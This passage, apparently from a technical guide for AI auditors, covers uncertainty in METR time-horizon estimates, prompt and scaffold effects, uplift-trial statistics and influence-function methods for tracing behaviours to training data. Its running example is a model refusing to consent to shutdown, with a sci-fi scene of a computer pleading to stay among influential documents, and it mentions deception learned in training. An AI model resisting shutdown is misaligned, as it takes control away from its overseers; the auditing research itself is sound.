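METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside the sampling interval, and that the selection of tasks is the main source of uncertainty. The width of the interval supports this, since its upper limit of 66 hours is more than 12 times its lower limit of 5.3 hours. Someone who saw only the interval would think the horizon could easily be far above 12 hours, but the alternatives in the table all fall below the headline figure. The lowest, at 5 hours 9 minutes, is slightly below the interval's lower limit.

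### What outside reanalyses found

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) refits the data with a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Moss tried four shapes for how ability grows over time, and they fitted past results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The 50% horizon reaches 125 years in mid-2032 under steady exponential growth and in late 2029 under one accelerating curve. A reply from METR's side suggested that some shapes would fit better than others if the data went back to 2019. Moss added the older data, and the fits still barely differed.

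Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length, and it is shorter for the random task. For a model that the METR commenter took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's horizon was about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's was 42 minutes.

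METR's side replied that its curve is fitted to the results of all tasks at each length, so the spread in difficulty already makes it shallower, and the 80% figure is closer to Moss's second definition. Moss withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the first, but doubted that its figure matched the second either. A statistician who works with METR had used the second definition in another Bayesian model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician suspected that this model differed from Moss's because Moss had included tasks whose human times are only estimates when measuring the spread in difficulty. An 80% horizon therefore depends far more on the analysis than a 50% horizon does.

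Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line implied by that assumption with a flexible curve shared by all AI models, and the curve predicted held-out families better on all 12 of their measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

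For some older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals, so METR's conclusion that analysts' choices keep estimates within those intervals doesn't hold for every model. For the strongest models, the curves are nearly identical.

The rate of progress is much less sensitive to errors in human times than any single horizon is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. In contrast, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number shifts the trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, for example if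 METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

### Where the measure stands

The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on May 8, 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For a model in that range, an auditor should report that the horizon is beyond what the tasks can measure instead of quoting a point estimate.

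METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes robustness checks and time-horizon diagnostics. Fitting a different curve cannot make up for the lack of long tasks.

### Prompts, scaffolds and effort

An analyst can refit a curve in seconds, but testing a different prompt or scaffold means running the agent again. METR estimates that a full evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least one to two weeks. It chooses the scaffold on a small development set, then runs the chosen setup on a separate, larger set of tasks.

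Choosing the setup on separate tasks avoids the inflation that comes from picking the best of many setups on the test itself. If 12 setups are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard error of 2 points each, the highest score will be about 3.3 points too high on average.

Even trivial changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's score. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators and spacing, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but the large effect of rewording an AI judge's instructions, described earlier, suggests that the problem persists.

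The choice of scaffold can matter less than people expect. In February 2026, METR published measurements made with Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference from results with its own scaffolds. But METR's intervals are wide enough that it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

When an evaluator changes several things at once, nobody can tell which change moved the result. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) replaced both the task suite and the software that runs the agents, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied yearly growth from roughly tenfold to seventeenfold. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Running the old tasks on the new software would separate the two effects.

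An auditor can sometimes bound the effect of a larger token budget without new runs. If 50% of runs succeed and another 10% hit the token limit while still working, extending those runs would give a success rate between 50% and 60%.

How to read the range depends on the claim. An attacker will try many prompts and keep the best, so a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability should rest on the strongest setup anyone can find. A claim about ordinary use should rest on the setups customers have, weighted by how often they use each one.

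### People with and without AI help

Some audits measure whether AI makes people more capable. The easiest evidence to collect is a comparison between people who chose to use AI and people who didn't. Suppose 40 of 100 AI users complete a difficult laboratory protocol, and 20 of 100 non-users do. The risk ratio, which is the first group's success rate divided by the second's, is 2. But the AI users may have had more laboratory training, a confounder that could alone produce the difference.

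The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is the strength that such a confounder would need. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

- E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or 3.41. To explain the whole difference, training would have to be 3.41 times as common among AI users as among the others and make success 3.41 times as likely. One of these ratios can be lower if the other is higher. For example, if training were only 2.5 times as common, it would have to make success six times as likely.

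The same formula applies to the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. With 100 people in each group, the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.26 to 3.17, and the E-value for 1.26 is 1.84. A fairly modest confounder could therefore make the result statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

Whether an E-value of 3.41 is large depends on the study. People who use AI for biology might well be more than three times as likely as others to have biology training. But a confounder of exactly that strength explains the whole difference only in the extreme case where all the AI users had training and 29% of the others did. Comparing the E-value with the effects of variables the study measured, such as education, helps to judge whether such a confounder is plausible. The E-value doesn't cover other sources of error, such as graders knowing who used AI.

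A randomised uplift trial assigns AI access at random, so the groups differ in training only by chance. Analysts still need sensitivity analysis to test how the result depends on their handling of dropouts and people who break the rules, and on their definition of success. Suppose each group starts with 50 people and loses five. Among those who finish, 18 of 45 succeed with AI and 9 of 45 without, a difference of 20 percentage points. If all the dropouts with AI would have failed and all those without it would have succeeded, the difference shrinks to 8 points. The opposite assumption raises it to 28 points.

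Participants can also bias a trial by choosing which tasks enter it. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. In February 2026, METR reported that some developers in a follow-up were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the follow-up would underestimate the benefit. An analyst can recalculate the result under different assumed speed-ups for the missing tasks, but the recorded times can't show which assumption is right.

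### Choices that nobody listed

A sensitivity analysis covers only the choices that someone thought to vary. The alternatives on METR's March 2026 list mostly lowered the 50% horizons. METR also said there that people's failed attempts at tasks should be accounted for, but left that for later. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, had explained that METR ignored these attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and that counting them would make the tasks longer. When ErnestScribbler counted them, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The regularization penalty had affected published results until March 2026, and no list of alternatives would have included it while everyone thought the fit was standard.

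Refitting the same tasks can't show how an agent would do on different work either. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Those ratios are one commentator's calculation and depend on the extrapolation, but they are far larger than any difference in the table for Opus 4.6.

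The best way to cover choices that an analyst has not tested is to let other people test them. Moss, Nguyen and Fithian, and ErnestScribbler could all test choices that METR had not, because METR had published the result of each attempt at each task.

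## Tracing a behaviour to training examples with influence functions

The diagnostics so far apply to test results, but an auditor may also want to know where a behaviour came from. Suppose a model, told that an experiment is over, refuses to consent to being shut down. A developer could find the training documents that contributed to that answer by deleting one at a time, retraining the model without it and checking whether the answer changes. But a training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and each retraining would cost about as much as the original run. Influence functions estimate the effects of these deletions from a single trained model.

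*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method from robust statistics into machine learning. In one example, a logistic regression predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. The training data included 24 young children, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 were larger than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then calculated each training patient's influence on one of the errors, and the four remaining children scored 30 to 40 times as high as any other patient.

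### Deriving the formula

Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) over n training examples zᵢ. At the minimum, the gradient ∇R (the vector of slopes) is zero. Giving one example z a small extra weight ε moves the minimum by some amount Δ, and the gradient must be zero at the new minimum too:

- ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

For small ε, the first term is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how R curves around θ̂. The second term is approximately ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives:

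- Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Now let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the shutdown refusal. Deleting z means setting ε to −1/n, so:

- change in f from deleting z ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of f shows which parameter changes would strengthen the behaviour, and the gradient of L shows how the example pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, because the parameters move further in directions that barely raise the loss on the other examples. Some papers report the effect of adding weight to an example instead of deleting it, which reverses the sign, so an auditor should check what a positive score means.

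In linear regression, the influence formula gives a first-order approximation to the effect of deleting an example. With loss ½(y − xᵀβ)², an example with residual r has gradient −xr, and H is XᵀX/n. The predicted change in the coefficients is therefore −(XᵀX)⁻¹xr. The exact change is this vector divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. Omitting that factor made the prediction fail for the high-leverage point in the five-point example. For neural networks, Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, use a measure of an image's influence on itself that is mathematically the same as leverage. By checking the 20% of training images with the highest values, they found 94% of the wrong labels.

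The behaviour has to be measured by a smooth function of the parameters. Accuracy is unsuitable because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) investigates which sentences teach a model grammar, using the difference in log-probability between a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one. An auditor could similarly compare the shutdown refusal with an answer that consents in much the same words. This helps to separate documents about shutdown from documents that merely resemble a chatbot's style.

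### Convexity is sufficient but not necessary

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum, that the Hessian is invertible, and that the change is small. The minimum can be local, as long as the loss curves upwards in every direction there, but papers often add the stronger condition that the loss is convex everywhere, as Koh and Liang did. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) derive the formula under the weaker condition in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*.

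For example, the one-parameter loss (θ² − 1)²/4 has two separate minima, at −1 and 1, so it isn't convex. Its curvature at θ = 1 is 2. If someone adds an example with loss θ and weight 0.1, the formula predicts that this minimum will move by −0.1/2, to 0.95. The true new minimum is at 0.946. If the loss were convex, a new training run would also be guaranteed to reach this minimum, but here a run that starts near −1 ends near −1.05.

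In the same example, the formula fails when the change is too large. With a weight of 0.4, it predicts a minimum at 0.8, but the right-hand valley has disappeared and the only minimum left is near −1.16.

### Why large networks fail even the weaker condition

Large networks have many flat directions, in which changing the weights does not change the loss. In a network built from ReLU units, a common type, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The loss has no curvature along that path, so the Hessian has no inverse. Other directions are nearly flat. Li and colleagues found that the features an image classifier, ResNet-18, computes from its inputs had more than 100,000 times as much variance in some directions as in others. Inverting the covariance matrix of such features magnifies small errors in the least variable directions.

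Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of R is then not zero, and the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang tested such a case with a small image classifier of 2,616 parameters, which was still improving after 500,000 steps. Their estimates correlated at 0.86 with the results of actual retraining, which made the method look robust.

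Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained a small network on the Iris data set of flower measurements, which let them compute the Hessian exactly. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature in every direction, the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, re-examined these experiments because the cause of the fragility was still unclear. They also examined how researchers validate influence estimates.

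### How damping changes the ranking

The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. Each document's score in a direction is then the product of its gradient and the behaviour's gradient, divided by the curvature plus λ. The analyst's choice of λ can determine which document ranks first. Suppose document A has a product of 1 in a direction with curvature 0.001, and document B has a product of 20 in a direction with curvature 1. With λ = 0.001, A ranks first, with a score of 500 to B's 20 or so. With λ = 0.1, B ranks first, with a score of about 18 to A's 10.

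| Damping λ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 19.8 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 18.2 |

A ranks first with little or no damping, and B ranks first with λ = 0.1. As λ grows further, curvature matters less, until the ranking depends only on the products of the gradients.

Damping doesn't reliably fix negative curvature. With λ = 0.01, a direction with curvature −0.009 would turn a product of 1 into a score of 1,000, and one with curvature −0.011 would turn it into −1,000.

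A value of λ means little without knowing how large the curvatures are. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for their image classifier, and Basu and colleagues used 0.001 for the network without weight decay. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature, a relative setting that is easier to compare between models. An auditor should recompute the ranking with λ several times larger and several times smaller, and distrust any document that ranks near the top at only one setting.

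### What a damped score estimates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explained much of the disagreement with retraining. They showed that damped scores approximate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response. In words, it is the change in the model when someone gives one example more or less weight, while holding the model's other predictions and its parameters close to where they already are. If θˢ denotes the parameters at which training stopped, the new parameters are the θ that minimises:

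- (1/n) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

Here ε is again −1/n for a deletion. The last term is a penalty for moving the parameters, and its strength λ is the damping constant. Dᵢ is the Bregman divergence, a penalty for changing the output on training example i. If u is the new output and uˢ the old one, then:

- Dᵢ = L(u) − L(uˢ) − ∇L(uˢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)

This is the height of the loss at u above the tangent line drawn at uˢ. With squared error, it is proportional to (u − uˢ)². For an ordinary language-model loss, it measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved and does not depend on the correct next word.

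When ε = 0, both penalties are zero at θˢ and never negative, so the trained model minimises this objective even if training stopped early. Repeating the earlier derivation gives the same formula with G + λI in place of H. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. G never has negative curvature, so G + λI always has an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) therefore describes the damped score as the exact influence for this objective, not an approximation to the influence for the original one.

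Retraining without an example can change a model in the opposite direction to the proximal Bregman response. Suppose a one-parameter model is learning the average of ten numbers, which is 5, but training stops when its estimate reaches 4. One of the numbers is 9. If someone deletes it and trains to the end, the estimate rises from 4 to 4.56, the average of the other nine numbers. The estimate rises even though the 9 was pulling it upwards, because finishing the training raises it by more than deleting the 9 lowers it. With λ = 0, the proximal Bregman response is a fall from 4 to 3.44, and the influence formula predicts a fall to 3.5. An auditor who wants to know which way the 9 was pulling would learn more from the proximal Bregman response than from retraining.

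Bae and colleagues identified five sources of disagreement between influence scores and retraining. The three largest were starting again from scratch, the penalty for moving the parameters, and incomplete training. Linearising the network and solving the equations approximately caused much smaller errors. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, influence scores correlated at 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response but at −0.55 with retraining from scratch.

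A high score means that the trained model's answer is sensitive to the document's weight while nearly everything else stays fixed. An auditor can't conclude from it that a model trained without the document would have answered differently. Grosse and colleagues expect the scores to miss changes in which a network reorganises its internal representations or forms a new circuit. The scores might therefore fail to identify a batch of early documents that led a model to develop a general skill at deception.

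### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has one row and one column for each parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it would have 64 billion billion entries. No one can store such a matrix, let alone invert it. In practice the calculation runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the behaviour.
2. Multiply it by an approximate inverse Hessian, once.
3. Compute the gradient of each candidate document and take its product with the result of step 2.
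4. Sort the documents by score and read those at the top.

Koh and Liang handled step 2 with an iterative method that has to start again for every new behaviour. It can need thousands of passes, each of which takes about as much compute as a gradient. The methods in the table replace the Hessian with something simpler.

| Method | Replacement for the Hessian | What it ignores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
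| Gradient similarity | The identity matrix | All curvature | One gradient per document |
| TrackStar | Average products of compressed gradients, in blocks | Links between blocks, detail lost in compression, gradient size | One gradient per document, plus storage for the compressed versions |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices per layer | Links between layers, and between a layer's inputs and its output gradients | A pass over sample data, then inversion of the small matrices, in addition to the document gradients |
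| EK-FAC | K-FAC's directions with re-estimated curvatures | Links between layers, and curvature that K-FAC's directions don't capture | As for K-FAC, plus a further pass and more memory |

Gradient similarity can misjudge which training examples are helpful, even on easy problems. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the Hessian out of the influence calculation, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. But many images with the same label were actually harmful.

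K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) assumes that a layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. This lets it split the layer's large curvature matrix into one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the full matrix would have 4.5 million billion entries, while the two smaller ones have 285 million between them. EK-FAC keeps the directions that these matrices define but measures the curvature along each one separately, which brings total storage to about five times the size of the layer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that this extra step did not clearly improve attribution in their small language models, so it may not always be worthwhile.

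TrackStar, introduced in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024), compresses the problem furthest. It divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, which the training software has already recorded. It then uses a random projection to reduce the whole gradient to 65,536 numbers, corrects for correlations among them, and scales every resulting vector to the same length. The correction also uses gradients from the test questions, because otherwise the top results tend to be documents that repeat the questions' template wording, such as "is located in the following country".

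Chang and colleagues applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages in its training data. The compressed gradients for a collection of that size come to about 24 trillion numbers, but a developer can reuse them for every later query. To work at this scale, TrackStar scores how closely the gradients of a passage and a query align, instead of estimating how much the behaviour would change without that passage. A passage with a high score may not state the fact in question, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did.

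### Searching the data of a 52-billion-parameter model

Before 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions had about 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion. The main remaining obstacle was computing document gradients, because searching the entire training set would have taken as much compute as training the model, and a separate search for each query would have multiplied that. They tried two shortcuts. One was to search only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. The other was to scan at least 10 million unfiltered sequences, about 5 billion tokens, for many queries at once.

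One query was the shutdown refusal. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay. But the refusal came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant, while the scores were computed for smaller models that had only been pretrained. The scores suggest how a model could have learned to give such an answer, but they don't explain why fine-tuning did not remove it.

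No single document accounted for any of the behaviours in their detailed analysis. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the answer by about 2.7. No sequence scored that high for any of the eight queries they plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. An auditor should therefore expect many small contributions, and would learn more from themes that recur in the top few hundred sequences than from the highest-ranked one.

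The list can also contain false leads. Grosse and colleagues noticed that sequences whose influence came from only a handful of tokens often looked irrelevant, and they set aside the most extreme cases. A document that ranks high for several unrelated behaviours is also suspect, since its rank usually reflects a large gradient rather than relevance. Running a few unrelated queries alongside the real one will expose such documents.

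### Methods that avoid inverting the Hessian

Influence functions in their original form still have a poor reputation for large networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that they perform poorly in practice and presents the proximal Bregman response as a classical remedy. Other researchers have avoided the inverse Hessian altogether.

Kreer and colleagues use a covariance instead of dividing by the curvature. Starting from the trained model, they repeatedly make small random changes to the parameters, while pulling them back towards the starting point and towards low training loss. After each change they record the loss on every training example and on the query. If the losses on a training example and the query rise and fall together, training on that example probably helps with the query. The parameters move further in flat directions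 than in steep ones, which has the same effect as dividing by the curvature.

The method works with singular Hessians and any differentiable network, and Kreer and colleagues report that it predicts retraining results as well as the best existing methods. It also scores single words, and in Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, it linked "She" with the French "elle". But every nudge requires running the model on all the candidate documents, so EK-FAC needs less compute when there are many queries. The strength of the pull acts much like damping, and nobody has a rigorous rule for choosing it.

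Unrolled differentiation calculates, at each step of the training run, how a slightly lower weight on one example would have changed the parameters, then carries that change forward to the next step. It doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, or the Hessian to be inverted. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) reports that it tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes more computation. The paper also proves, without assuming convexity, that influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation when training is long enough. This may explain why influence functions work better in deep learning than their original derivation suggests. Because the calculation has to follow the training run for each example or group of examples, it is better suited to checking a short list of candidate examples than to searching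 the whole training set.

### What an auditor needs access to

All these methods need the model's weights and the training documents, which outside auditors rarely have for a frontier model. TrackStar also uses records from the training software, and unrolled differentiation needs the order in which the model saw the data. Auditors can practise on open models such as Pythia, whose training data are public. The results may not carry over to frontier models, though, since Grosse and colleagues found that influential documents changed greatly with model size.

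More realistically, the developer would run the search on queries that the auditor writes. With stored gradients of the kind TrackStar uses, this would take fairly little compute, and the developer could redact private documents before sharing the results. The auditor would also need to know the damping, the layers included, the share of the training data searched and whether the search covered fine-tuning data. If the developer searched only 1% of the documents, the most influential one was probably not among them.

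## Checking training-data attributions by retraining

A ranked list of training documents predicts that removing the top documents would weaken the behaviour. The direct check is to remove them, retrain the model and measure the change. Bae and colleagues found that influence scores can disagree badly with the results of retraining, even in a small network. Random variation between training runs adds to the disagreement.

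### One data set, many models

Deleting a row from a regression has a single result, but retraining a neural network can give many, because the random starting values and the order of the examples can differ between runs. Hardware can add variation even if the developer fixes both. Processors that add many numbers in parallel may add them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors, and thousands of training steps can amplify those errors. Retraining with or without a given document therefore gives a distribution of possible models.

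This variation can easily hide the effect of one document. Suppose deleting a document lowers the log-probability of a refusal by 0.01 on average, while the log-probability varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. To estimate the effect with a standard error of 0.005, a developer would need 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. Pairing runs helps, as it did when comparing two models on the same tasks. Each pair would have one run with the document and one without it, both using the same starting values and data order. If the paired results had a correlation of 0.95, 40 pairs would be enough.

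Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore ask how deleting an example changes the distribution of trained models. They tested this on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, comparing the predicted effects of deleting single examples with the effects measured by retraining. The correlation was close to zero with one run per deletion, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of runs. Some earlier failures of leave-one-out tests may thus reflect noise in the retraining more than errors in the attribution. But a small network is a favourable case, and nobody can train a large language model hundreds of times for each document.

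Which examples are most influential also depends on whether influence is measured on the average prediction or on the variance between training runs. On the concrete data, the researchers ranked random groups of examples by how much removing them changed each measure. The top tenths of the two rankings shared only 8% of their groups, about what chance would give. A document might leave a model's average refusal rate unchanged but make that rate vary much more between training runs. Both effects matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the developer's next model will behave the same way.

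In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of averaging on a language model. LoRIF is an attribution method that compresses stored gradients, so that a developer can search them faster and keep more detail in the same space. They took 1,024 passages of text and chose 50 of them at random. They trained GPT2-small, a model with 124 million parameters, once on all the passages and then once more for each of the 50, leaving out only that passage. They did this with each of 50 random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in training), for a total of 2,550 runs.

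For each of 487 test passages, they compared the predicted effects of the 50 deletions with the measured effects, averaged over seeds. The mean rank correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that stores gradients without this compression. The 95% intervals, 0.385 to 0.408 and 0.353 to 0.377, don't overlap, but they reflect only the choice of test passages. A different set of 50 deletions might have given a different gap. Even with this much averaging, the predictions were only moderately accurate, though some of the shortfall may be due to remaining training noise.

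### The linear datamodeling score

Larger deletions have larger effects, which are easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, is now the standard test of attribution methods. It works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time.
2. Train several models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test query.
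3. Predict each average by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured averages across subsets.
5. Repeat for other queries and average the correlations.

Noise enters this score from two sources. Retraining on one subset gives different outputs each time, and the attribution scores also vary, because the analyst computes them from a particular trained model and sometimes with random projections. Both kinds of noise lower the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for the first. If ρ is the correlation without retraining noise and R is the number of runs per subset, then:

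- expected correlation = ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Here λ is the variance between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance between subsets that is due to the data. The table uses their median estimates of λ to calculate the highest expected score a perfect attribution method could achieve.

| Model and task | λ | Highest score, 1 run per subset | Highest score, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
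| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, predicting text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The image classifier started from new random values in every run, while BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained weights. This probably explains much of the difference, and suggests that tests of pretraining would need more runs than tests of fine-tuning. The formula also shows why attribution methods score so low in leave-one-out tests. If the standard deviation is 0.01 across the effects of different deletions and 0.1 across runs, λ is 100. A perfect method would then score about 0.10 with one run per deletion and 0.89 with 400.

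Vary and colleagues correct for the noise instead of averaging it away. With two runs per subset, half the squared difference between them estimates the noise variance. Subtracting half of that estimate from the variance of the two-run averages leaves the variance due to the data. This let them reproduce the usual five-run score just as accurately with two to five times fewer retrainings. Ordinary rank correlations are also slightly biased when there are few subsets. With a standard correction, 32 subsets gave the image classifier's score as accurately as 96 did without it. They can also predict how well attributions averaged over many models would score, often from only two of those models.

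In the main comparison by Li and colleagues, on GPT2-small and 232,585 passages, EK-FAC scored 0.39, LoRIF 0.34, TrackStar 0.26 and plain gradient similarity 0.06. EK-FAC took 20 hours to process 487 queries because it recomputes the training gradients. LoRIF took under five minutes once it had stored the gradients.

A good LDS doesn't guarantee that an attribution method has identified the right documents. The test removes a random half of the data, while an auditor wants to know the effect of removing a few hundred chosen documents. It also checks only the order of the predictions, not their size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that K-FAC and similar approximations often misjudge the size of an effect by a large factor even when they rank effects well. An auditor therefore shouldn't turn an attribution score into a claim such as "removing these documents would halve the rate".

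### Following a single training run

Another way to deal with randomness is to hold it fixed and ask about the run that actually happened. Unrolled differentiation, described earlier, does this. If sₜ is the change in the parameters after step t, per unit of weight removed from one example, then for ordinary gradient descent:

- sₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)sₜ + (η/B)gₜ

Here η is the step size, Hₜ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and B is the number of examples in a batch. The last term, gₜ, is the example's gradient if the batch contains the example and zero otherwise. With a single parameter and ηH = 0.01, 37% of a push remains after 100 more steps and 0.004% after 1,000. In a flat direction, where H is zero, the push does not fade.

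MAGIC, a method that Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published in 2025, works backwards through the training run from one behaviour of the finished model. This gives the effect of every training example on that behaviour at once. Each effect has a single value because the starting weights and data order are held fixed.

This method requires the developer to reproduce the run step by step and to repeat the backward calculation for each new behaviour. SOURCE, a related method that takes less compute, approximates the run by a few segments. Sindlinger and colleagues left both out of their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries. Both also rely on small changes in weight, so they can be wrong about large deletions. A result for one run doesn't show whether another run on the same data would have produced the behaviour, so an auditor who wants to know that still needs several runs.

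### Removing a grammatical pattern from a corpus

Those tests check whether scores predict the effects of deletion. Sindlinger and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked sentences contain the information the model needed to learn from. They removed every sentence they could find containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For each, they counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact. The training sets for the grammar tests ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

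Filtering worked well for most of the grammar. Words like "anymore" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". Given pairs of one correct and one incorrect sentence, the full model with 5.6 billion training tokens preferred the correct one 86% of the time. The filtered model did so 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering had much less effect on facts, where accuracy on those the corpus supported fell from 18.8% to 15.1%.

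The table shows the share of relevant sentences in the top ten for BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by shared keywords, and for the best of three attribution methods (gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC). The grammar results are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

| What the researchers removed | Best attribution method | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (but not "there are all cars") | 86% | Lower |
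| Words that need a negation | At most 51% | Lower |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | At most 51% | About the same |
| "The boy hurt himself" (but not "herself") | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

The comparison puts keyword search at a disadvantage on facts, because the researchers ranked sentences by how much better they matched the correct statement than an incorrect one. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", a keyword search can look only for "France", since "Paris" is in both. Keyword search did substantially better when the researchers ranked sentences only by how well they matched the correct statement. K-FAC was the best attribution method for all four grammatical patterns, but TrackStar was best for facts, so neither is a safe default.

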